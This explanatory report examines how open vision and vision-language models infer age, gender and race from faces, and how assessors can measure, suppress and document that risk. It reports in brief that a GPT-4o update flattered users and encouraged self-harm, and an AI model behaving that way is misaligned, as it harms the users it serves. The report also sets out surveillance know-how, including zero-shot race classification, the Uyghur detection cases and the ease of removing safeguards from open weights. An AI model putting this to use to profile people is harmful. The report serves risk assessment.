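# Demographic inference with open vision models: measuring, suppressing and documenting a misuse risk

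## What demographic inference is and what open weights change

Demographic inference means guessing which social groups a person belongs to, such as an age band, a gender or a race, from data about them. The data can be a name, an address or a list of purchases, or, in computer vision, photographs and video frames. Many models that can make such guesses are free to download, and most of their developers did not train them to do this.

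*PrivMark* (2026) studies privacy leaks from vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. It includes a small example with LLaVA-v1.5, a model with open weights, meaning anyone can download its parameters, run them and alter them without the developer's involvement. When asked to describe a street photograph, LLaVA-v1.5 produced a paragraph about a man in a white and black shirt on a corner with cars, a bus and traffic lights. It answered a question about the man's race with one word, "Indian".

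That word could refer to a nationality, an ancestry or an appearance, and the man might describe himself with a different one. Race is also a protected attribute, meaning that the law restricts discrimination based on it or the processing of data about it. Someone who wanted to pick out members of a group could ask the same question about every photo in a large collection. A researcher could do the same to check whether a photo archive leaves that group out.

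Face recognition, unlike demographic inference, compares one face with another, either to check a claimed identity (one-to-one matching) or to search a gallery of known people for the closest match (one-to-many matching). In *UFPR-PEs*, Diano, Biesseck and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on videos of Brazilian politicians. Their network turned each face into an embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent an image internally, and they then measured how similar two embeddings were. A search of this kind can identify only people already in the gallery, while demographic inference assigns a person to a category and works even on someone who is in no database.

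Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* that a demographic category rarely identifies anyone by itself. It can still narrow a search, and one model can both infer categories and identify individuals. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested CLIP, a general image-text model not built for face recognition, and it picked the right celebrity out of 100 names 59.2% of the time.

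### Three routes from a picture to a label

The oldest method is a dedicated classifier, a model trained to output labels such as gender or race. For *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built a widely used dataset of 108,501 face images labelled by race, gender and age group, and trained such a classifier on it. A detector first finds each face in a picture. A neural network then turns the face into an embedding, and a final layer computes a score for each category in the training labels. The model outputs the category with the highest score. Training fixes the list of categories, so adding one requires new labelled examples and further training.

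CLIP needs neither. Radford and colleagues trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, with the sole task of working out which text belonged to which image. One part of the model, the image encoder, turns a picture into an embedding, and a second part, the text encoder, turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Training pushed the two embeddings of a true pair towards the same direction and those of false pairs apart. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

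cos(I, T) = (I · T) / (‖I‖ ‖T‖)

I is the image embedding and T is the text embedding. The numerator is found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Dividing by the lengths of both vectors makes the value depend only on their directions. The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

This gives anyone a way to do zero-shot classification, which is sorting images into named categories without training on labelled examples of that task. The user writes each category into a short caption, and the model computes the cosine similarity between the photograph and every caption. It multiplies each similarity by a scale factor s, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, and converts the results into shares that add up to one:

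p(k) = exp(s · cos(I, T_k)) / Σ_j exp(s · cos(I, T_j))

The numbers in the following example are invented, with s = 100.

| Caption | Cosine similarity | Share with three captions | Share without the first caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a young person" | 0.25 | 86.7% | – |
| "a photo of a middle-aged person" | 0.23 | 11.7% | 88.1% |
| "a photo of an old person" | 0.21 | 1.6% | 11.9% |

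A difference of 0.02 in similarity becomes a ratio of more than seven to one. The last column shows a weakness of these percentages. When the user deletes the first caption, the same photograph gets 88% for "middle-aged", although its similarity to the "middle-aged" caption has not changed. The formula divides 100% among the captions the user supplies, so "none of these" is a possible result only if the user adds it as a caption.

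Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating CLIP*, used 10,000 FairFace images to show how much the list of labels affects CLIP's classifications. When the list combined race and gender labels with words for criminals and animals, CLIP put 35.0% of the children aged three to nine under one of the criminal or animal words. Adding one more label, "child", reduced this to 4.3%. Agarwal and colleagues observe that any user can define a class, and CLIP will return some result for it whether or not the class makes sense.

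A vision-language model such as LLaVA-v1.5 combines an image encoder with a language model. The encoder turns the picture into embeddings, and the language model uses these and the text of the question to generate an answer, usually one word fragment at a time. Newer diffusion models start from a fully masked answer and fill it in over many steps. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) tested both types on gender and race with FairFace images.

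In either case the label is text, and it depends partly on things unrelated to the face: the wording of the question, the answers offered, and any training that taught the model to decline. Atabuzzaman and Thomas found that on multiple-choice questions about images in general, the accuracy of the newer type collapsed when the right option was shorter than the wrong ones. "Black" is shorter than "Southeast Asian", so a careless multiple-choice test of race could be skewed in the same way. With free answers, somebody has to decide which category a word like "Indian" belongs to.

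### What a probe finds

A model's embeddings can contain information that doesn't appear in its answers. Researchers test for this information with a probe, a small classifier trained on the embeddings. They run a set of images through the model, save the embeddings from one layer, pair each with a demographic label, and train the probe to predict the label. The model itself stays unchanged. If the probe does well on faces outside its training set, a simple calculation can extract the attribute from the embeddings.

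Krug and Stober (2025), in *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, applied this to three older networks trained to name the animals and objects in ImageNet, a standard image collection. The networks cannot output any of FairFace's labels, and their training data included no FairFace pictures. Krug and Stober crossed seven races, nine age bands and two genders into 126 groups, took up to 128 faces from each, and held back a tenth for testing. The probes separated age groups most clearly. They also separated some ethnic groups and, among the middle-aged, men from women, but less strongly. With so few faces per group, a probe can memorise its examples, so the score on the held-back faces matters more than the training score.

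Probes can also show that a model's embeddings contain information that its zero-shot answers fail to use. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues cropped the eye region from 11,299 frontal photographs and used CLIP to classify gender, labelling an image male if it was more similar to "male" captions than to "female" ones. The best version of CLIP was right for 98.8% of the men and 54.9% of the women, an overall accuracy of 75.6%. Using some labelled examples to adjust the cut-off raised overall accuracy to 85.3%, and a probe on the embeddings reached 85.9%. The cut-off therefore accounted for most of the gap between the zero-shot classifier and the probe, and an evaluator who saw only the zero-shot result could have underestimated how much CLIP can infer about gender from eyes alone. Radford and colleagues had earlier found a larger gap on race. For faces in FairFace's White category, zero-shot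 CLIP matched the race label 58.3% of the time, while a probe on the same model matched it 93.4% of the time.

The same holds for models that answer in words. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) reports units tied to gender, age band and race inside the image encoders of CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and another open model, InternVL2. When a model replies that a person's race "cannot be determined", the embedding may therefore still contain it. This is why ordinary suppression (any change meant to stop a model from revealing or inferring an attribute) is treated separately from erasure, which removes the information from both the embedding and the answer.

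A successful probe does not show that the model uses the attribute. In tests on medical images, *Shortcut or Overlap* (2026) found that the amount of demographic information in a model's embeddings did not predict how much a disease classifier built on those embeddings relied on that information. Probes can also miss an attribute that is still present, because most are linear and can only add up weighted entries of the embedding. In the same study, a slightly more complex classifier predicted age from embeddings on which linear probes did no better than chance.

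### What the labels mean

All three routes and every probe depend on labels that somebody attached to pictures. A label can be perceived, meaning that an observer assigned it, or self-reported by the person in the picture. Most face datasets, including FairFace, hold perceived labels.

Kärkkäinen and Joo started from the race categories of the US Census Bureau. They counted Latino as a race, arguing that observers can judge it from the face, although official practice often treats it as an ethnicity. They split off Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian because these groups looked clearly distinct to them, and dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found too few pictures. The seven remaining groups were White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. The faces came mainly from public Flickr photographs, and they adjusted how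 many they drew from each country so that White faces would not dominate.

Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then judged the race, gender and age group of each face. If at least two agreed, their answer became the label. If all three differed, three more workers judged the face, and it was discarded if they could not agree either. Finally, Kärkkäinen and Joo trained a model on these first labels, ran it on the dataset, and manually checked the faces where its predictions differed from the workers' labels.

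Nobody asked the people in the photographs to label themselves. The procedure also removed the faces that observers found hardest to classify, and its final check would have missed any mistake that the workers and the model shared. A model that scores 95% on FairFace's race labels has matched the judgments of a few paid observers on 95% of the faces they could agree on. FairFace's age labels are also observers' estimates, even though age has a true value in a way that race does not.

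Other annotators would have drawn the boundaries between racial categories differently. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) compared FairFace with three other face datasets, merging categories where necessary so that all four used Black, White, East Asian and South Asian. They trained one classifier on each dataset and tested it on the rest. The classifier trained on the BFW dataset matched 90.3% of BFW's own labels but on average only 72.2% of the labels in the other datasets. For the FairFace classifier, the drop was from 85.7% to 81.0%. To test whether a shortage of training faces could have caused these drops, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. In three of the four datasets, these classifiers agreed with one another more than the classifiers from different datasets did, despite having far less training data. This suggests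 that the datasets follow conflicting rules for assigning people to racial categories.

The four classifiers disagreed more about some groups than others. Khan and Fu measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.96 for Korean faces and 0.94 for Icelandic ones, but 0.47 for Filipino faces and 0.35 for Balochi ones (the Balochi are a people of western South Asia). Each group had only a few dozen pictures, so the exact values should be given little weight. But the differences are large enough to matter, because a model's "accuracy on Asian faces" may mainly reflect how many of those faces fit the observers' idea of the category.

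Self-reported labels describe the same population differently. The politicians in Diano and colleagues' dataset had declared their own race or colour in official election records, using the categories of the Brazilian census. *Parda* is the largest category, with 45.3% of the population in 2022. It has no counterpart in the schemes common in the United States and Europe, and none of FairFace's seven answers is correct for a *parda* politician. Two people of the same descent may legitimately declare different categories. Diano and colleagues also warn that electoral quotas and public funding may affect what candidates declare.

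Gender has a similar problem. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) notes that an image can only support a judgment of perceived gender. Automatic labels repeat annotators' judgments on a larger scale. Observers hardly ever choose "nonbinary". It makes up less than 1% of the gender labels in one dataset that offers the option, and FairFace does not offer it.

Some researchers use skin tone instead, hoping it is a more objective measure. In *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) had 165 people rate skin tones and found that the order of the scale and the type of image affected how much the raters agreed. The annotators for *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used a ten-tone scale and chose exactly the same tone for 38.8% of people, and most of their disagreements were between neighbouring tones. Skin tone is also a poor substitute for race, because Kärkkäinen and Joo's measurements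 show that it does not separate groups such as East Asian and White.

The kind of label an assessment needs depends on the harm it examines. Perceived labels work well for harms based on appearance, such as a landlord turning away people who look foreign. If the harm is a model revealing a fact that someone has kept private, only that person's own report can show whether the model guessed correctly. High accuracy against perceived labels is therefore good evidence that a model could aid discrimination based on appearance, but weak evidence that it could reveal private facts.

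### What changes when the weights are public

When a company offers a vision-language model as a hosted service, every photograph and question passes through its servers. The company can require an account, keep a log, block questions about race before they reach the model, and close the account of someone who uploads ten thousand faces. It can also withdraw a function altogether. According to Kärkkäinen and Joo, most commercial providers had stopped offering a race classifier by 2019. These controls are imperfect because users find wordings that get past filters, but the operator can see the attempts and respond.

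Once users download a model's weights, they can copy, modify, host and redistribute them beyond the developer's view, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes. The developer has no account to close and no central log to review. A developer can publish a filter along with the model, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such external tools trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. Users can also train the model further to stop it from refusing requests or to teach it new categories.

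Corrections to an open-weight model also don't reach copies that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues contrast two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month. It could stop distributing the model, but existing copies would still work. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that an improved version helps only where downstream developers adopt it. Someone who wants a model that will name a person's race has good reason to keep an old version that does.

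The need for substantial computing power and skill, which Tse and colleagues see as a limit on misuse of the largest open models, hardly applies to demographic inference. CLIP has been public since 2021, and Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues ran their experiments on a single RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card released in 2018.

Open weights also help auditors. Outside researchers can check an open model for bias without the developer's permission. They can train a probe to test whether its embeddings encode race, which they cannot do with a hosted service that returns only text, but the same access lets others use the embeddings to infer a person's race. A hospital or an archive can also run an open model on its own machines, without sending pictures of faces to a company.

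A developer or assessor who finds this capability in an open model can measure it, suppress it, document it, or combine these responses. Measuring means testing how well the model infers each attribute, for which groups and against which kind of label, using probes as well as questions. Suppressing means changing the model or its training so that it no longer reveals or infers the attribute. With open weights, the change has to be in the weights themselves, because users can remove any safeguards around them. Documenting means publishing the test results, along with the uses the developer intends and those it rules out. Documentation leaves the capability in place and depends on people reading it. A developer can measure and document before or after release, but suppression after release doesn't change the copies people already have.

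## Documented harms and what an open model would add to them

Whether to measure, suppress or document a capability depends on who might misuse it and what they would do with the model's guesses. An assessor can test a misuse scenario after specifying who the actor is, what images they have, which attribute they want to infer, what decision they would base on it, and what tools they already have. Without these details, a claim such as "the model can infer race" is too vague to test.

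Each of these details affects how a model should be tested. A model that does well on posed portraits may do badly on footage from a camera above a street. FairFace has no Uyghur category, so a high score on its seven races doesn't show much about whether a model can tell Uyghurs from Han Chinese, the country's majority. Which errors do harm depends on the decision the software informs. If police stop everyone it flags, they harm people flagged by mistake as well as those flagged correctly. To judge what the model adds, evaluators need to compare it with the existing tools.

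In the table, "documented" means there is evidence that someone used demographic inference in this way. "Attempted" means someone built, offered or ordered it for that purpose, and "hypothetical" means neither is publicly known.

| Actor | Images held | Attribute | Decision | Existing tools | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police force | Street camera footage | Uyghur or not | Whom to watch, stop or question | Dedicated classifiers, identity checks, face matching | Documented, though evidence of use is thin |
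| Online platform | Users' pictures and videos | Uyghur or not | What to review or remove | Dedicated classifiers, human moderators | Attempted |
| Shopping centre or advertiser | Video of passers-by | Age, gender | Which advertisement to show, how to price the space | Dedicated classifiers | Documented |
| Blackmailer, relative or police officer | Profile photographs | Sexual orientation | Whom to expose or arrest | Dating apps, location data, seized phones | Hypothetical |
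| Armed force | Drone video | Age, sex, ethnicity | Whom to attack | Human analysts, dedicated classifiers | Hypothetical |
| Landlord | Applicants' photographs | Race | Whom to turn away | The landlord's own eyes | Hypothetical |

### The detection of Uyghurs in China

The best-documented case concerns the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim Turkic people of north-western China. According to estimates in the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms* (2021), authorities in Xinjiang have detained between 1 million and 1.8 million Uyghurs and members of other minorities since 2017. The Chinese government denies mass detention and describes the camps as training centres.

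Much of the evidence on Uyghur detection comes from IPVM, an American research firm that covers the video surveillance industry. IPVM openly condemns the technology, but it relies largely on the firms' and Chinese authorities' own documents. In *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, presented to the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, IPVM's government director traced the demand to the state (Healy, 2021). In 2017 IPVM found a draft standard from the Ministry of Public Security that listed "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur" among the attributes face recognition systems should detect. The ministry never published that draft. A national standard from the same year specified "ethnicity" and "skin color" without naming any group.

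Local authorities were more explicit. IPVM found 12 government projects, most from 2018 and 2019, whose purchasing documents required Uyghur detection. None was in Xinjiang. Most of the buyers were police forces, in places as far apart as Beijing, Gansu and Fujian, but one was a court in the southern city of Yulin. The documents did not identify the software suppliers.

Other documents connect the function to particular firms. In January 2018, Huawei tested face recognition software from Megvii on its own servers and cameras. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) describes Huawei's confidential report on the test, which listed a "Uyghur alarm" among the basic functions that had passed. Huawei had left the report on its public website.

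Dahua, the world's second-largest maker of surveillance equipment, advertised "real-time Uyghur warnings" in its software for police. According to Healy, this meant the system could automatically send a report to police when a camera picked up someone it classified as Uyghur. A Dahua document from March 2020 mentioned tracking "Uyghurs with hidden terrorist inclinations", without giving any criteria.

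Alibaba built the same attribute into a cloud service for moderating online content, a use that an assessment limited to street cameras would miss. A programmer's guide listed "Is [the face] Uyghur?" among the questions the service could answer, and the service could flag matching pictures for review or removal.

Several firms also described ethnicity detection in patent applications. SenseTime, one of China's largest face recognition companies, gave the example of searching for a middle-aged Uyghur man with sunglasses and a beard. Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences described a system that classifies people as either Han or Uyghur. A patent application shows what a firm thought worth protecting, but it may never lead to a product. Huawei's test report and Dahua's advertised warnings are stronger evidence because they concern working software.

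The firms' replies ranged from denial to partial admission. Huawei told IPVM that the report was "simply a test" and had seen no real-world use, but did not explain how it could be sure. Megvii said that it did not design its products to target or label ethnic groups, but would not discuss the document on the record. China's foreign ministry called the report "purely slander". Before the police warnings came to light, Dahua had denied selling an ethnicity-focused function, according to Biometric Update's *Investigation reveals Dahua biometric systems sent ethnicity warnings to Chinese police*.

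Hikvision, the largest manufacturer, shows how hard it is to verify that a firm has withdrawn a function. In 2019 its Chinese website described a camera that could identify Uyghurs. In July 2022 the company claimed to have stopped fitting cameras with software that could identify ethnic minorities. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) reports on a $6 million contract that Chengmai County, Hainan, awarded five months later. The contract specified a Hikvision product with Uyghur detection in the "Standard Configuration". Hikvision was not the contractor, so the document does not prove that the company itself was still supplying the function, but a public buyer could evidently still order it.

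Chinese police were still seeking software to identify Uyghurs in public places as late as 2023. The German outlet Table.Media found police tenders for it from Shanghai, Zhejiang and Chengdu, according to the Indian news agency ANI. For *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), the research group C4ADS mapped surveillance purchases in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) reports that the mapping used more than 300,000 government and company records. Kondi found procurement networks built to stay ahead of sanctions and export controls. The C4ADS research is strong evidence that surveillance purchasing persists, but a surveillance contract need not include ethnicity detection.

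#### What is known about actual use

There is much less evidence of use than of products and orders. The most specific figure comes from a New York Times investigation of April 2019, which Hong Kong Free Press (2019) summarised. It reported that one city in central China had checked whether residents were Uyghurs 500,000 times in one month. The investigation also described police using the technology in wealthy eastern cities such as Hangzhou and Wenzhou. The number of scans does not show how many people the software flagged, how often it was right or what the police did next.

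American sanctions notices provide less independent evidence than they seem to. In December 2021 the Treasury barred Americans from trading certain securities of nine Chinese firms, including Megvii, SenseTime, Yitu and CloudWalk. It said Megvii had developed software that could recognise Uyghurs and automatically alert the authorities, and CloudWalk had developed software to track Tibetans and Uyghurs and alert the authorities if too many gathered. But the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse* cited "press reporting" for its account of a police platform in Xinjiang that looked exclusively for Uyghurs, so it does not independently confirm the news reports about that platform.

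Nor does buying a system prove that it works. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed some 76,000 government procurement notices and found that coordination between systems was partial and their efficacy uncertain. The ministry's draft standard had asked for only 70% accuracy in detecting Uyghurs. A calculation with invented numbers shows what this could mean outside Xinjiang. Suppose a city has 100,000 residents, 100 of them Uyghur, and the software is right about 70% of Uyghurs and 70% of everyone else:

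- Uyghurs flagged: 0.70 × 100 = 70
- Others flagged: 0.30 × 99,900 = 29,970
- Precision, the share of flagged people who really are Uyghur: 70 / 30,040 ≈ 0.2%

The result is so low because the base rate, the share of the population that belongs to the group, is only 0.1%. Police who acted on every alarm would mostly stop people who are not Uyghur. They would still put 70% of the city's Uyghurs under suspicion because of their appearance, and a more accurate model would increase that share.

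Some of the harm occurs even when the software is inaccurate. Zuhre, a Uyghur who now lives in Turkey, told The China Project that she used to fear that visiting friends would set off the cameras around their apartment buildings. People in her position cannot know what the software detects, so they may avoid friends and mosques even where it works badly or is switched off.

### Advertising, outing and weapons

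Demographic inference has been used to measure audiences for public advertising. In 2020 the privacy commissioners of Canada, Alberta and British Columbia found that the property company Cadillac Fairview had placed cameras in the directory screens of 12 shopping centres and used software to estimate the age and gender of passers-by without their valid consent. The company maintained that it was not identifying anyone, but a contractor had kept about five million numerical representations of faces.

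The harm depends on how the guess is used. Counting how many women walked past a screen affects each of them very little, apart from the collection of their data. Choosing an advertisement by apparent age or gender can do more harm, for example if a screen shows a job offer only to people who look like young men. An assessor should test these as separate scenarios, because errors in a count can cancel out, but each error in choosing an advertisement affects a particular person. An open model would probably add little in either case, because specialised products for estimating age and gender already exist.

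The outing of LGBT people from photographs remains hypothetical in the sense used here, although some researchers have claimed that a model can predict sexual orientation from faces. Outing by other digital means has already happened. In 2021 The Pillar, a Catholic news site, used commercially available location data linked to the dating app Grindr to report on a senior American priest, who resigned. Such data records what a person did, so it is far stronger evidence than a guess from a face.

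That comparison suggests that an open model would add little harm where such data is available, but photographs are much easier to obtain. A relative, a classmate or a local official could run a model on pictures from a public profile without buying anything. A wrong guess could also do harm. Where people face violence or arrest for being gay, an accusation that seems to come from a computer may be enough to provoke either, and the accused has no obvious way to disprove it. A test for this scenario should therefore record whether the model answers at all, as well as how often its answer is correct.

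Autonomous weapons that select people by apparent age, sex or ethnicity are also hypothetical, in that no public evidence shows that any armed force has fielded one. In a 2015 open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, AI and robotics researchers warned that autonomous weapons would be well suited to killing members of a particular ethnic group.

Under the laws of war, a person is a lawful target mainly because they belong to an armed force or take part in the fighting. A weapon that chose targets by age and sex would therefore still attack farmers and surrendering soldiers, even if it recognised men of fighting age perfectly. If the aim is to kill an ethnic group, a more accurate weapon does more harm. An army with its own engineers has little need of a general open model to build such weapons. A small armed group using commercial drones might gain more, though it would still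 have to obtain the drones and explosives and make the system work in flight.

### What patents reveal about surveillance

A study of papers and patents offers broader but less direct evidence. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) collected more than 19,000 papers published between 1990 and 2020 at CVPR, the leading computer-vision conference, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. They read 100 of each closely and found that 90% of those papers and 86% of those patents described extracting data about humans, a category that included images of streets, homes and offices. In the same sample, 71% of the papers and 65% of the patents concerned human bodies or body parts.

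They then searched the full collection by computer, counting a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one word from a list. By this measure, computer-vision research had contributed to more than 11,000 surveillance patents. Between the 1990s and the 2010s, the number of papers cited in surveillance patents grew more than fivefold, and their share of all papers cited in patents rose from 50% to 79%.

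The word list makes the figure of 11,000 hard to interpret. It contains "surveillance" and "facial recognition", but also "hand", "man", "office", "street" and "recommend". A patent on sorting fruit could be counted because it contains the phrase "on the other hand". Kalluri and colleagues inspected ten random patents for each word and removed words they considered unreliable, such as "store". They also argue that their count may be too low, because patents and papers often refer to people as "objects". One paper on classifying objects mentioned only in the small print of a figure that its classes included "person sitting".

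The size of each error is unknown, so the count is not a reliable estimate of how many patents concern surveillance. It is even less informative about demographic inference, because the list includes "ethnicity", "caste", "gender" and "transgender" but the total does not separate patents with these words from the rest. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used a narrower definition in its own study of the field, limited to algorithms such as face recognition that could be used to surveil individuals or groups. It cautioned that any one topic, such as surveillance, may account for only a small part of computer vision work.

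*Nature* published a later version in 2025 as *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Nature Asia, 2025). The publisher's press release, reproduced in Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, repeats the size of the collection, the fivefold increase and the figures of 90% and 86%, but not the count of 11,000.

Papers with no stated connection to people also contributed to surveillance patents. Methods for separating a moving object from its background, for example, can help track pedestrians. A developer's statement that a model was not meant for surveillance is therefore weak evidence about its later uses. The finding also means that a surveillance firm can draw on decades of published methods, whether or not a particular model is released.

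### What a general open model changes

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the harm expected with the release minus the harm expected without it. This risk can be small even when abuses are severe, if the people responsible already have what they need.

The Uyghur cases support the view that an open model would add little to these harms. Megvii's alarm passed Huawei's test in January 2018, three years before CLIP became public. The Chinese state could order the function from several suppliers, and sanctions have not stopped it from buying surveillance technology. Chinese identity cards also state the holder's ethnicity, so the state can match a face to a card or an official record instead of guessing.

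ChinaFile's *'Because There Were Cameras, I Didn't Ask Any Questions'* (2020) describes the experience of Vera Zhou, a student from a Muslim minority. She usually got past identity checks by claiming that she had forgotten her card and acting like a wealthy Han student. In 2019 she scanned her card and looked into the camera at a shopping centre checkpoint, and an alarm sounded because of her identity record, not her appearance.

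General models also have practical weaknesses. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union calls vision-language models unreliable, citing an IPVM test of one security product in which some results were "incredibly impressive" and others "incredibly bad". Models have been improving quickly, so this weakness may not last. Organisational obstacles are likely to last longer, because a city would still have to connect its cameras and train its police even if the model were free. Reuters examined Chinese tenders for software that compiles files on individuals and noted that bureaucracy and cost can get in the way.

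The case for a large addition begins with cost and skill. Healy told the tribunal that ethnicity detection is a separate product from face recognition and a significant investment. A developer would need thousands of Uyghur faces, and assembling them would probably take thousands of hours of labour. A general model that already recognises the group removes this expense. The saving can be expressed as a break-even point:

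n* = F / (c_g − c_d)

F is the one-time cost of building a dedicated classifier, c_g is the cost of running the general model on one image, and c_d is the cost of running the dedicated classifier on one image. The general model is cheaper below the break-even point of n* images. If, to use invented numbers, F is $50,000, c_g is a tenth of a cent and c_d is a thousandth of a cent, the break-even point is about 50 million images. A ministry that analyses video from thousands of cameras would soon pass that number and save money with a dedicated classifier. A landlord, a small police force or a vigilante group would never process that many images, and few of them could pay $50,000 to build a classifier.

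An open model would change which groups can be targeted more than it would change the price. A dedicated classifier covers only the groups its developer chose, whereas someone with a general model can type in a new one, including one that became a target only last week. The model may identify members of that group poorly, especially if few captions in its training data named the group. But trying takes almost no effort, and the user can also search for visible signs such as a headscarf or a style of beard.

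Text search also changes the scale of the harm, because it works on pictures already collected for other purposes. Schneier (2026), in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, discusses a news report on intelligence officers who search huge amounts of video in plain language, for instance for someone who has changed clothes several times in a day. That example concerns behaviour, but a query can just as easily include a demographic term. Someone could then use a school's photo archive or a recording of a protest to find members of a group years later.

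Open models would also make misuse harder to detect. Researchers learned of the Chinese systems from tenders, manuals, patents and a test report on a public website, which all existed because one organisation was selling to another. Exposure led the footballer Antoine Griezmann to end his sponsorship deal with Huawei over the Uyghur alarm, and a communications executive at its Danish branch to resign. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer issues no tender and has no supplier to sanction. The lack of documented cases involving open models is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for commercial products.

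On this evidence, a general open model adds little for a wealthy state pursuing a group it has already singled out. It probably adds more when the actor has a small budget, when no vendor has built a classifier for the targeted group, or when the search covers old pictures. No documented case yet shows an open model causing harm in these situations, so this judgement rests on costs and capabilities.

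Each release also changes the baseline for judging the next one. CLIP and LLaVA are already public, so a new model adds only what it does better than they do. If every developer reasons this way, a series of releases can greatly extend what a misuser can do, even though each looks harmless alone. An assessor can reduce this problem by comparing the new model with both the best open model already available and a fixed older model, using the images and categories of the chosen scenario. For the police scenario, the comparison would use low-resolution street footage and the particular minority at risk, and would also include a dedicated classifier.

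## Measuring how well open models classify age, gender and race

Most published measurements of demographic inference concern age, gender and race, because large sets of faces with these labels already exist. Researchers usually show a model faces from these sets, ask it for the attribute and report accuracy, the share of answers that match the labels. Accuracy depends on the test as well as the model. *FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) asked the open model LLaVA-OneVision to choose the age band of FairFace faces from four options. It was right 88% of the time when the wrong options were random and 53% when they were close to the right one.

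### The steps of a test

An assessor who wants a score that bears on a particular misuse should take these steps in order:

1. Choose the attribute, the categories and the kind of label to suit the harm.
2. Collect pictures like those the feared user would have.
3. Fix how much of the scene around the face the model sees, the wording of the question and the answers on offer. Then repeat the test with a few variations, because a misuser can try several and keep the best.
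4. Count refusals and unreadable answers separately from wrong answers.
5. Report results for each group, with the number of pictures and the wrong labels that the model gave.

A score also needs a baseline, and random guessing is not always the right one. In *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition*, AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues (2024) merged FairFace's ages into five bands. Of the 10,954 test faces, 5,630 were in the 20 to 39 band, so a program that always gave that answer would score 51%. The model they trained for the task scored 80%, which is much less impressive compared with 51% than with the 20% expected from random guessing.

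### Race

Atabuzzaman and Thomas report the most detailed recent results on race. They tested three conventional vision-language models and six diffusion models on 1,988 FairFace pictures, 142 for each combination of seven races and two genders. They listed the seven race labels as options A to G and asked for one letter, so random guessing would score about 14%. They showed the models every face twice, once in a tight crop with little besides the face and once in a loose crop that included some background.

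With the loose crop, InternVL2.5-8B matched 69.32% of the race labels, Qwen2.5-VL-7B matched 68.41%, and Dream-VL, a diffusion model, matched 68.11%. With about 2,000 pictures, each score has a margin of error of roughly two percentage points, so the differences are too small to rank the three models. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

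| Model | Type | Race, tight crop | Race, loose crop | Gender, tight crop | Gender, loose crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | Conventional | 61.8 | 69.3 | 93.6 | 96.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Conventional | 62.9 | 68.4 | 93.1 | 96.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Conventional | 56.5 | 59.6 | 96.1 | 95.9 |
| Dream-VL | Diffusion | 63.7 | 68.1 | 94.1 | 97.2 |
| Dimple | Diffusion | 47.6 | 59.6 | 92.2 | 96.8 |
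| LaViDa-LLaDA | Diffusion | 40.5 | 50.7 | 85.3 | 95.7 |
| LaViDa-Dream | Diffusion | 41.0 | 49.0 | 89.9 | 95.1 |
| LLaDA-V | Diffusion | 36.4 | 47.5 | 83.6 | 95.7 |
| MMaDA-MixCoT | Diffusion | 23.1 | 23.8 | 80.2 | 93.9 |

These averages combine groups with very different results. The next table shows how often four of the models matched the label for each group, again in per cent and with the loose crop.

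| FairFace group | InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Dream-VL | LaViDa-Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 90.1 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 95.1 |
| East Asian | 91.9 | 87.3 | 93.7 | 96.1 |
| White | 79.9 | 84.2 | 78.9 | 62.0 |
| Indian | 70.4 | 76.1 | 76.1 | 49.3 |
| Middle Eastern | 57.8 | 54.2 | 47.9 | 23.9 |
| Latino | 53.5 | 39.1 | 52.5 | 11.6 |
| Southeast Asian | 41.6 | 51.1 | 35.9 | 5.3 |

Each group has only 284 pictures, so scores near 50% have a margin of error of about six points, but the differences between groups are far larger. Reporting only InternVL2.5's average of 69% would understate the risk to Black and East Asian people and overstate it for Southeast Asians.

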